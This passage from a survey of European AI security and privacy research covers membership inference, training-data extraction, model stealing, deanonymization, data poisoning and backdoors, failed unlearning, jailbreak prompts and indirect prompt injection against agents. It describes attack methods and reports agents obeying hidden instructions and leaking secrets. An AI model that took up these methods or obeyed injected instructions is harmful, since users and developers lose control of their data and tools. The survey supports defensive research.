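| Attack | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate, CIFAR-10 | The same, CIFAR-100 |
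|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss means member | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% can be too high if members are rare. Suppose an attacker checks 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were patients at the clinic. With LiRA's CIFAR-10 figures, the attacker would correctly identify 84 patients and wrongly flag 99 other people. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA finds 2.2% of members, so the attacker would identify 22 patients and wrongly flag about one other person.

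LiRA needs a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for most datasets, which was practical because a small image classifier took six minutes to train and they could use the same shadow models for every record. An attacker can reduce the computation by training only models that have not seen the record, which lowers the true-positive rate by at most a fifth. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), LiRA is still widely regarded as the best attack of its kind at extremely low false-positive rates.

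### Differential privacy

As with adversarial examples, a failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe. Differential privacy, a bound on how much one person's record can change what a computation outputs, deals with every possible attack at once. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results:

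Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε is small, training is almost equally likely to produce a given model with or without the record. The term δ allows for a small chance that this fails.

The definition directly limits membership inference. Let S be the set of models that would lead an attacker to say "this record was in the training data". By the formula, the attacker's true-positive rate is then at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can find more than about 0.27% of members. With ε = 8, the bound is about 298%, which doesn't restrict the attack because the true-positive rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

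The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD. In ordinary training, the developer works out how each record in a small batch would change the network's weights and applies the average change. In DP-SGD, the developer shrinks any record's contribution that exceeds a fixed size and adds random noise to the total. The shrinking limits how much any one record can change the weights, and the noise hides most of that change. Each step weakens the guarantee a little, so the developer adds up the privacy loss over all of training to get ε.

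The noise also hides some of what the model should learn. A guarantee of ε = 1 makes models much less accurate on many tasks, so some researchers have proposed defences that have no formal proof but seem to stop the known attacks.

### Defences that protect only the average record

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) of SPY Lab tested five such defences in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*. They argue that even a true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate can mislead if it is computed over the whole dataset. They imagine a "defence" that reveals whether one particular person is in the training data and nothing about anyone else. It would pass the usual tests, because one exposed person among 50,000 hardly changes the result.

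Real models also expose some records far more than others. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's training images, and ran LiRA on each image separately. LiRA found 4% of members across the whole dataset at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed image. The most exposed images were mislabelled or strange, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land.

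Training 20,000 models to test a defence is impractical for almost everyone, so Aerni and colleagues trained 64 for each defence and planted 500 canaries, images chosen to be as vulnerable as the most vulnerable real ones. They adapted the attack to the defence where necessary. The attack's true-positive rate was between twice and more than 50 times as high on the canaries as on ordinary images.

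One defence trains the final model only on synthetic images, not the private ones. It looked like one of the safest of the five on ordinary images, but the attack found 72.2% of its canaries. Another, HAMP, scrambles the model's confidence scores, and LiRA found only 2.1% of members. The researchers then ignored the scores, looked only at the class the model predicted for slightly shifted or mirrored copies of each image, and found nearly three times as many members. Many defences against adversarial examples had also passed weak tests.

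Papers on these defences had compared them with much less accurate DP-SGD models, which made DP-SGD look impractical. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for accuracy and reached 91% on CIFAR-10. The tuned model's ε was above 100 million, too high for a meaningful formal guarantee, but the defences with similar accuracy still leaked at least 5.5 times as much. DP-SGD's added noise and its limit on each record's influence evidently reduce leakage even without that guarantee.

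The experiments used only CIFAR-10, and two of the defences were slightly more accurate than the best DP-SGD model tested. DP-SGD, too, stopped protecting the most exposed images when pushed to about 92% accuracy. A model may need to memorise some unusual examples to do well on similar ones, in which case no defence could combine the highest accuracy with privacy for everyone.

### Leaks from data that only guides training

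A hospital with few scans of its own might use them only to pick similar images from a large public collection, a step developers call data curation, and then train a model on the public images. The model is never trained on the hospital's own scans, so it seems safe to release.

*Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) shows that private data may be exposed even when it is used only to select public training data. Three of the four researchers are at CISPA, including Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic, and Jagielski is at Anthropic. Their attacker knows the public collection and the selection method, and tries to find out which of a list of candidate records guided the selection. The public collection had 12.8 million images, and the stand-ins for private data included photographs, satellite images and medical images.

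They studied two ways of choosing images. The simpler one scores each public image by its similarity to the closest private image. This leaks a lot, because a single private image can determine the score. Even an attacker who saw only which images had been selected could identify every private image that had influenced the selection. But in one medical dataset, 98% of the private images were not the closest match for any public image, so they had no influence and the attack could not find them.

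The other method, TRAK, estimates how much each public image would help the model on the private data and averages this over all the private images. With a large private dataset, the average obscures each image's contribution, and attacks did little better than guessing. It obscures much less with a small one. In a test with 1,000 private images, the attack found 100% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 98.4% when the simpler method was used. The averaging therefore gives the least protection to hospitals with small datasets, which are the most likely to want curation.

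Attacking the finished model is harder. The attacker has to plant a few images in the public collection beforehand, each likely to be selected only if a particular private record is in the private data, and then look for traces of them in the model. With 100 private satellite images, this attack identified up to 21.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Wahdany and colleagues first checked that five planted images left a detectable trace in a training set of up to a million images. After that, they tested only whether the planted images were selected, without training a full model each time. The 21.4% figure therefore depends on the trace also being detectable in the other settings.

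They also added noise to both selection methods to make them differentially private. With ε = 10, the attack on the 1,000 images found 1.1% of members for the simpler method and 1.7% for TRAK, compared with 1% for guessing. Removing the most exposed private images did not solve the problem, because others became exposed in their place. How much the noise reduces the quality of the selected data still needs detailed study.

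Boenisch and Dziedzic have also studied memorisation in CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. *Captured by Captions* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more closely a model matches an image with its caption if it was trained on that pair. Pairs with the wrong caption were memorised most, much like the mislabelled images in the SPY Lab's tests. The part of the model that processes text contributed more to memorisation than the part that processes images. Some changes to training, such as giving each image several differently worded captions, reduced memorisation and made the model more useful, whereas reducing memorisation usually makes ordinary classifiers worse.

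### The dispute over large language models

Membership inference seems the obvious way to find out whether a company trained its chatbot on someone's book. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, reported some success with a method that uses the words a model rates least probable in a passage. If the model gives even those words fairly high probabilities, the passage was probably in its training data. They tested the method on Wikipedia articles about events before and after the models' training.

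Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that existing attacks barely beat guessing in most tests. They used models whose training data is public, and tested the attacks on passages from the same sources that were and weren't in that data. They give two reasons for the failure. The models are trained on an enormous amount of text, most of it only about once, so a single passage leaves little trace. Texts also often overlap, so a passage that was never in the training data may still contain sentences that were.

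Earlier attacks may have succeeded because of the choice of test data. If all the non-members are newer than the members, an attack can succeed by recognising recent text. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed this problem in eight published test sets, where classifiers that did not use the language model did better than the best attacks.

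Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) responded with a much stronger attack in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They ran LiRA on language models with up to a billion parameters, which meant training many shadow models from scratch. The attack worked, so the earlier failures were partly due to weak attacks, but it was still far from reliable under realistic conditions. The largest commercial models are much larger, and an outsider can't afford to train even one shadow model of their size.

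Dziedzic and others have tried to get a clearer answer by testing a whole collection at once. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) combines many weak signals from a large set of the owner's passages and compares the result with that for similar passages the owner never published. The method correctly distinguished parts of the training data of public models from unseen text, with no false alarms. It requires the owner to have unpublished text of the same kind, and any systematic difference between the two sets could again mislead the test.

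The same approach works for images. CISPA's 2026 yearbook describes a method for detecting whether copyright-protected pictures were used to train an image generator. *CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that an owner with as few as 70 pictures can establish this with more than 99% confidence. An artist with a portfolio therefore has a better chance of proving it than someone with a single photograph.

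Boenisch's current project, Privacy4FMs, aims to prevent such leaks. According to a CISPA press release on idw, a German science news service, she wants to provide a formal privacy guarantee that covers a large model from its first training on web text through later adaptation for a particular job. Existing methods mostly protect one stage, and *Curation Leaks* is an example of what can go wrong between stages. She also plans to relate the success rate of attacks to privacy risks under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A European Research Council grant funds the project.

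### Jailbreak prompts from online communities

Zhang's group has also studied attacks that other people invented. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets, posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks and sorted these by similarity into 131 groups. Most academic work on jailbreaks at the time tested prompts that researchers had written or generated themselves, so it showed little about what ordinary users were doing.

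People shared and improved jailbreaks much as others share software. Over the year, they increasingly posted them on websites that collect prompts rather than on discussion forums. The researchers found 28 accounts that kept refining their jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

Shen and colleagues tested a selection of the jailbreak prompts by combining them with 390 questions on 13 forbidden topics. With repeats, this produced 107,250 test inputs, which they ran on six language models. None of the models resisted the jailbreaks on every topic. Five of the prompts succeeded about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. Developers have since replaced all six models, so these success rates don't describe current ones.

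## ETH Zurich: what language models reveal and how training data can corrupt them

Membership inference requires a particular record to test. An attacker without one may want to see what a chatbot will reveal. Florian Tramèr's SPY Lab at ETH Zurich has studied this kind of attack on commercial products, often with co-authors at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The papers tend to give an attack's cost in dollars, and the researchers usually warn the companies before publishing.

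### Getting training data out of a chatbot

Training data extraction means recovering training passages or images from a model's outputs. Early attempts seemed to recover little. Researchers had verified only about 600 passages from GPT-2, an early language model, because they had to search the web by hand for each one. Yet others found that many models could complete about 1% of their training data when given the beginning of each passage. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) investigated why the two figures were so far apart.

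The researchers began with nine models whose training data is public. They assumed an attacker who can send prompts and read the answers but cannot see the training data. They prompted each model with short random snippets of Wikipedia, collected a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of output and searched the training data for matches. They counted a passage as memorised only if 50 tokens in a row matched exactly. Most models yielded between several hundred thousand and nearly three million different passages, which showed that this existing attack worked far better than anyone had been able to check before.

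Companies keep the training data of commercial models secret, so the researchers assembled nine terabytes of public web text as a stand-in. A long exact match in this text almost certainly means that the model memorised the passage, but the counts are too low because the stand-in can lack passages that the model memorised. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them, compared with 70 in the stand-in.

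"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" reports that ChatGPT at first seemed to leak less training data than any other model tested, with only 0.02% of its output matching known web text. The researchers then found that asking it to repeat one word forever could make it drop its conversational style and produce text like raw web pages, some of it copied verbatim from its training data. With $200 of queries they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. About 17% of the outputs they checked for personal information contained memorised details such as email addresses or phone numbers.

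The training that turned the model into a chatbot had hidden the memorised text without removing it. The researchers gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 passages they knew it had memorised, and it completed only 3.5% of them. A related OpenAI model without the conversational training completed 75%. A company that tested only the finished chatbot in the usual way would have concluded it had memorised very little.

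Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the flaw in August 2023, waited 90 days before publishing and worked with the company to mitigate it. The attack didn't work on any other commercial model they tried, so the ChatGPT figures are now out of date, but extraction is still a problem. *Hidden Risks of Jev*, a security study from October 2026, describes it as an established type of privacy attack and cites newer work that recovers private information from the memory AI agents keep of past interactions.

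### Recovering part of a commercial model

Companies also keep their models' weights secret, and often their size. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this an outsider could learn through the API, the interface developers use to send queries. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, while Tramèr and Daniel Paleka were at ETH.

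To choose the next token, a language model first condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer then turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the hidden state and z is the list of scores, which the model converts into probabilities. W is a matrix with one row for each token and h columns, where h is the hidden dimension and is much smaller than the vocabulary. The first Llama models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of between 4,096 and 8,192. All 32,000 scores therefore depend on a few thousand numbers, which leaves a pattern that an outsider can detect.

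Suppose a model knows only four words and has a hidden dimension of 2. If the hidden state is (a, b), let the four scores be a, b, a + b and 2b − a. An attacker who sends three prompts might see this:

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Scores the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| Second | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, −1 |
| Third | (5, 5) | 5, 5, 10, 5 |

The third list of scores is twice the first plus the second. Any later list will also be a combination of the first two, so the attacker can conclude that h is 2 without seeing a hidden state. Geometrically, each list is a point in four-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane.

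The same reasoning holds at any size. If the scores from n prompts form the columns of a matrix Q, then Q = W · H, where the columns of H are the hidden states. The rank of Q, which is the number of linearly independent columns, can't exceed h, and it equals h when there are more than h sufficiently varied prompts. Rounding errors make every column look slightly independent, so the researchers computed Q's singular values, which measure how far the data extends in each direction. The first h are large, and the rest drop sharply to almost zero.

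The method found the true hidden dimension to within one on five of six open models. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it found 757 instead of 768, of which the model turned out to use only 757.

The calculation also recovers W, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix. No attacker could remove this ambiguity completely. For example, the toy model would give the same scores if it stored b before a and swapped the columns of W to match.

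Commercial APIs don't show the full list of scores, but OpenAI's and Google's showed the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let developers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues could combine these two features to reconstruct the full list. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the entire last layer of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the dimensions of two versions of GPT-3.5, for about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that the numbers were right and asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 dimensions.

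OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers don't specify what each company changed. Their suggested defenses include removing the control over scores, refusing requests that use it together with the probabilities, and adding noise to the scores. Each would make the API less useful to honest developers, some of whom use the control to restrict what a model can write.

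One layer is a small part of a model, and the researchers saw no immediate practical use for it. They also saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath, because the computations there are not linear. The paper matters mainly because it showed that an outsider could recover some of a deployed language model's exact weights.

### Working out who wrote a text

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab consider an attacker who collects someone's forum posts or obtains leaked messages, then uses an ordinary language model to infer personal details about the writer. In one of their examples, someone complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 correctly places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. The model need not have memorised the text or even seen it in training, so removing it from the training data would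 not protect the writer.

The researchers took 520 public Reddit profiles and labelled them by hand for eight attributes, including age, income, occupation and place of birth. They gave the comments to nine language models and had them infer the attributes. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%). The researchers estimate that models can do this at about 1/100 of the cost and 1/240 of the time that people need.

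The labels are the researchers' own judgements, which they did not check with the Reddit users. The 85.5% therefore measures agreement with careful human readers, who could also see which forum each comment came from. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that people can make the same guesses, so language models only speed up an existing risk. Staab and colleagues largely agree, but they consider the speed the main concern because an attacker can now profile thousands of people.

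Removing personal details from the text gave only partial protection. After a commercial tool had deleted every place name it detected, GPT-4 still identified the location correctly about 55% of the time, down from 86%. The tool helped mainly where people had stated the fact outright, and much less where the model relied on dialect or context. The models rarely refused to infer personal details. Google's refused most often, at 10.7%, and many of those refusals may have been responses to sensitive topics such as domestic violence.

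*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond inferring someone's age, job and city to identifying the person. Four of the six researchers, including Paleka and Tramèr, were at ETH Zurich. The attacker starts with one profile and searches a large set of others for the one that belongs to the same person. If nothing fits well enough, he makes no guess.

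Their system has four stages. A language model summarises what each profile reveals, a search by similarity of meaning produces a shortlist, a stronger model compares the candidates, and a confidence score determines whether the system names anyone. It works on ordinary posts, whereas older attacks, such as one that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, needed data in neat tables.

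To be able to check the system's answers, the researchers used people whose identities they already knew. They found 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. The system then had to find the right account for each profile among about 89,000. Recall is again the share of accounts it found, and precision is the share of its guesses that were right.

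| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Full system | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full system would match about 445 of the 987 people correctly and make about five mistakes.

People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page probably take little care to stay anonymous, so recall is likely to be lower for more careful users. Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over better, because a well-calibrated attacker can avoid guessing about careful users. They also ran tests that don't depend on such links, by splitting each person's Reddit history into two profiles. When they split it by film forum, the system found only 2.8% of users at 99% precision. It did much better with people who had written more. At 90% precision,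 it found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

The researchers did not try to unmask real pseudonymous accounts on Reddit or Hacker News. They did test a web-searching version of their system on interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. It seems to have identified nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, though the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

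Models may have memorised some Reddit and Hacker News posts, which could have made the matching easier. The results improved when the model reasoned for longer, and the researchers take this as evidence that memorisation alone can't explain them. That evidence is indirect, since nobody outside the companies that built the models knows what they were trained on.

Differential privacy does little to prevent this attack, because the posts are already public. Platforms can make it harder to download posts in bulk. The researchers doubt that AI companies can block the attack, because each stage looks like harmless summarising or searching. They published neither their code nor their data.

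### Planting bad data

By 2023, hundreds of papers had studied what an attacker could achieve by poisoning training data, but most assumed that the attacker could get examples into the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an attacker could do this with little money or skill and control over only a small number of web pages.

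Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, so anyone training on them has to download the pictures. By then, some of the websites' domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or around 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. Text from Wikipedia has a similar weakness. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the site makes its official copies on a predictable schedule, so a bad edit made just beforehand stays in the copy.

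Earlier experiments had shown that poisoning 0.01% of a dataset can be enough for some attacks, although the attacker in those experiments could also write the captions. The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind. They informed the maintainers of all ten datasets they had studied, and the maintainers of six now publish cryptographic hashes, which can be used to check whether a file has changed. However, this check also rejects images that have only been resized.

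Attackers often want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger such as a particular phrase. Ordinary tests miss it because they don't contain the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments with language models. In 2023, Javier Rando and Tramèr poisoned human-feedback data, the judgements that developers use to teach a model which answers people prefer, so that a trigger phrase made the model comply with harmful requests. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data, the text a model learns from first, can plant several kinds of backdoor.

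If poisoning a model required controlling a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%, larger models would be harder to attack because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters instead. The 13 researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Rando, who also worked at Anthropic, was the only one affiliated with ETH.

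They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each model's data also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make it produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. At Zhang and colleagues' rate of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

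Larger models are trained on more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example, and the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the researchers poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful questions after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate.

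Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the experiments don't show whether 250 documents could teach a model something more complicated, such as making an AI agent act harmfully in a particular situation. The researchers also didn't put their pretrained models through realistic safety training, which might remove the backdoor. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show whether the result holds for larger ones.

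### Unlearning that leaves the knowledge in place

A language model can learn dangerous information that nobody planted in its training data, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Even if the model refuses to share this knowledge, a jailbreak may get around the refusal. Unlearning methods are meant to remove the knowledge itself, so that a jailbreak cannot extract it.

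In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) at ETH Zurich and Princeton tested whether unlearning removes dangerous knowledge from a model. They assumed an attacker who has the model's weights and can change them. They used a seven-billion-parameter model and a benchmark of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. The original model answered 64.4% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with DPO, a standard method of safety training.

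| Biology questions answered correctly | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning or safety training | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After further training on 10 unrelated examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After cancelling a pattern in the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| With an optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

Training on ten unrelated examples can't have taught the model the dangerous material, so most of it must still have been in the weights. RMU, the strongest unlearning method for this purpose at the time, was the easiest to reverse. It had added a recognisable pattern to the activations, and once the researchers cancelled that pattern, the model did as well as before. They produced the optimised text with an automated jailbreak method that had failed against RMU in earlier tests but worked after they adapted it.

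RMU's developers designed it to defend against attackers who can only send queries, and they reported that further training on the removed material restores the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge both points but add that training on unrelated material also restores it, which makes RMU a poor safeguard for any model whose weights people can download. RMU may still be useful for a model that stays on a company's servers, although Doshi and Stickland recovered a moderate amount of the knowledge through queries alone.

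Deeb and Roger reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and found that others came back too, even ones not directly related. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) cites their work as an example of how to check that hazardous knowledge is gone.

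## Protecting AI agents from instructions hidden in what they read

Attackers can hide instructions in something a model reads for its user, such as an email. This is often easier than poisoning training data, which has to be done before the model exists. Researchers in Saarbrücken named the hidden-instruction attack "indirect prompt injection" in 2023. Researchers in Zurich built a widely used test for it and helped design a defence that limits what the attacker can achieve. One of the Saarbrücken researchers, now in Tübingen, argues that agents may always be vulnerable to such attacks.

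### Why hidden instructions work

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) called the attack indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Three of the six researchers, including Sahar Abdelnabi and Mario Fritz, worked at CISPA. Companies had begun to connect chatbots to search engines, inboxes and other software, so an attacker could write text that a chatbot would later retrieve, without using the chatbot themselves. Until the paper, most people had assumed that the attacker was the person typing into the chatbot.

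Greshake and colleagues got such attacks to work on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools, and on test applications they had built on GPT-4. Bing Chat, for example, could read the web page a user had open, and it followed instructions there that the user could not see. The demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible but did not show how often they would work. The researchers also worked out what an attacker might do, including stealing data, producing false summaries, and sending messages that spread from one email assistant to the next like a computer worm.

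The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database their own command separately from what the user typed. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one text. Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024) explain in *Whispers in the Machine* that special markers separate the parts and training teaches the model to prioritize the developer's instructions, but nothing enforces that priority.

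The developer also cannot train the model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because a user may want the agent to follow the steps in a manual or do what a colleague has asked for by email.

### AgentDojo

To compare defences, researchers need to know whether an agent resists attacks and whether it is still useful. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests both. All six researchers worked at ETH Zurich, and three also worked at the company Invariant Labs. The test has four simulated environments containing invented data, such as emails and bank accounts, and about 70 tools that an agent can use to read or change that data.

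Each environment has a set of user tasks and a set of injected tasks, which are the attacker's goals. In the banking environment, for example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, while the attacker uses a hidden instruction to tell it to send them as much money as possible. The researchers paired every user task with every injected task in the same environment.

| Environment | User tasks | Injected tasks | Combinations |
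|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

After each run, a short program checks the environment to see, for instance, whether the bill is paid and whether money has gone to the attacker. Some earlier tests had asked a language model to judge the outcome, but a hidden instruction might mislead the judge as well. AgentDojo reports three figures:

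- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share of combinations in which it solves the user's task without any harmful side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of combinations in which it does what the attacker wants.

Suppose an agent solves 12 of the 16 banking tasks when nobody attacks, so its benign utility is 75%. In the 144 combinations, it solves the user's task cleanly 90 times (62.5%) and carries out the attacker's task 36 times (25%). In the other 18 it does neither, so the user's task is left undone even though the attacker fails. An agent that refused every request would never obey an attacker, but its other two scores would be zero.

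The 2024 results are out of date because developers have since replaced the models. The more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because the weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. GPT-4o, one of the best at the time, followed the attacker's instructions in 92% of the Slack combinations. It never completed one travel attack, which required booking the most expensive hotel in Paris and emailing out the user's personal details.

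One simple defence had the agent choose the tools it would need, and give up the rest, before reading anything from outside. An agent that had to summarise emails would keep the tool for reading them but not the one for sending them, so it couldn't follow a hidden instruction to send one. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. However, the defence fails when the user's task needs the same tools as the attacker's, which was true of 17% of the combinations of user and attacker tasks. It also fails if the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read something.

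Researchers still use AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports tests of 13 models from six providers on it, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that AgentDojo now has over 900 combinations.

### Defences that passed only the fixed tests

Debenedetti and colleagues warned that a fixed list of attacks would not be enough, and built AgentDojo so that others could add new ones. Many developers still tested their defences only on existing attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each. The team came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, and included Florian Tramèr.

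The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that mark or repeat parts of the agent's text let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks, but more than 95% of the adapted ones. For Meta SecAlign, a language model that Meta trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the tests, the contestants together beat every defence in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

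The rates can't be compared across defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly used each defence's own test. They still see some value in programs that screen text for hidden instructions, since these stop careless attackers. All 12 defences relied on a language model or a similar classifier to recognise or resist the attack, so the study doesn't show how well a defence works if it is designed on the assumption that the model will be fooled.

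### How often agents leak and obey

An agent can also reveal private information while doing exactly what the user asked. This is hard to measure because whether information is private depends on the situation. A social security number, for example, may be shared with the tax office but not with an online shop. Evertz and colleagues, all four at CISPA, avoided this problem by hiding a secret string, such as a four-digit number, in one of the agent's tools and instructing the agent never to disclose it.

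They describe a session as a sequence that starts with the developer's instructions and the user's request, followed by everything the agent does:

τ = (x_sys, x_usr, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

An attacker can change the data in one tool, for example by sending an email, but can't alter the model or the developer's instructions. A leak occurs if the secret s appears inside some step aᵢ that the attacker can see. This definition makes leaks easy to count, but it misses some, such as when the secret is 1337 and the agent spells the number out in words.

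The researchers built ten agents from open models and gave each one email, notes, a calendar and cloud storage. They tried 14 kinds of attack, and every agent leaked the secret at least sometimes. Five defences reduced the attacks' success rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7, but the agent built on the largest Llama model still leaked the secret about 24% of the time with these defences.

Access to tools seems to make models worse at keeping secrets. In *Whispers in the Machine* (2026), Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters revealed a secret in 22.4% of attacks when the secret was in its own instructions and it had no tools, and in 63.0% when the secret was in a single tool. For the version with 8 billion parameters, the rates were 14.6% and 20.3%. The researchers suspect that developers train models to behave safely and to use tools in separate steps, which leaves gaps between the two. According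 to CISPA's entry for the paper, it appeared at a security conference in July 2026, but the models it tested date from 2024 and are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

A public competition gives a better idea of how well those commercial models resist such attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest run by Gray Swan AI, an American security company, with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios for a share of $40,000. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and also gave the user an innocent-looking final answer.

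Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Models' capability was only weakly related to their robustness, so the pattern that Debenedetti and colleagues saw in 2024 may no longer hold.

Attacks were in some ways easier in the contest than in practice, because participants saw the whole conversation before their text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn, not as an estimate of real attacks. But even a rate of 0.5% means one success in every 200 attempts on average, and sending 200 emails costs almost nothing. The participants' success rate stayed roughly constant throughout the contest.

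*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a similar, earlier contest that Gray Swan ran with 22 models in spring 2025. Gray Swan now repeats the newer contest regularly, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the reading

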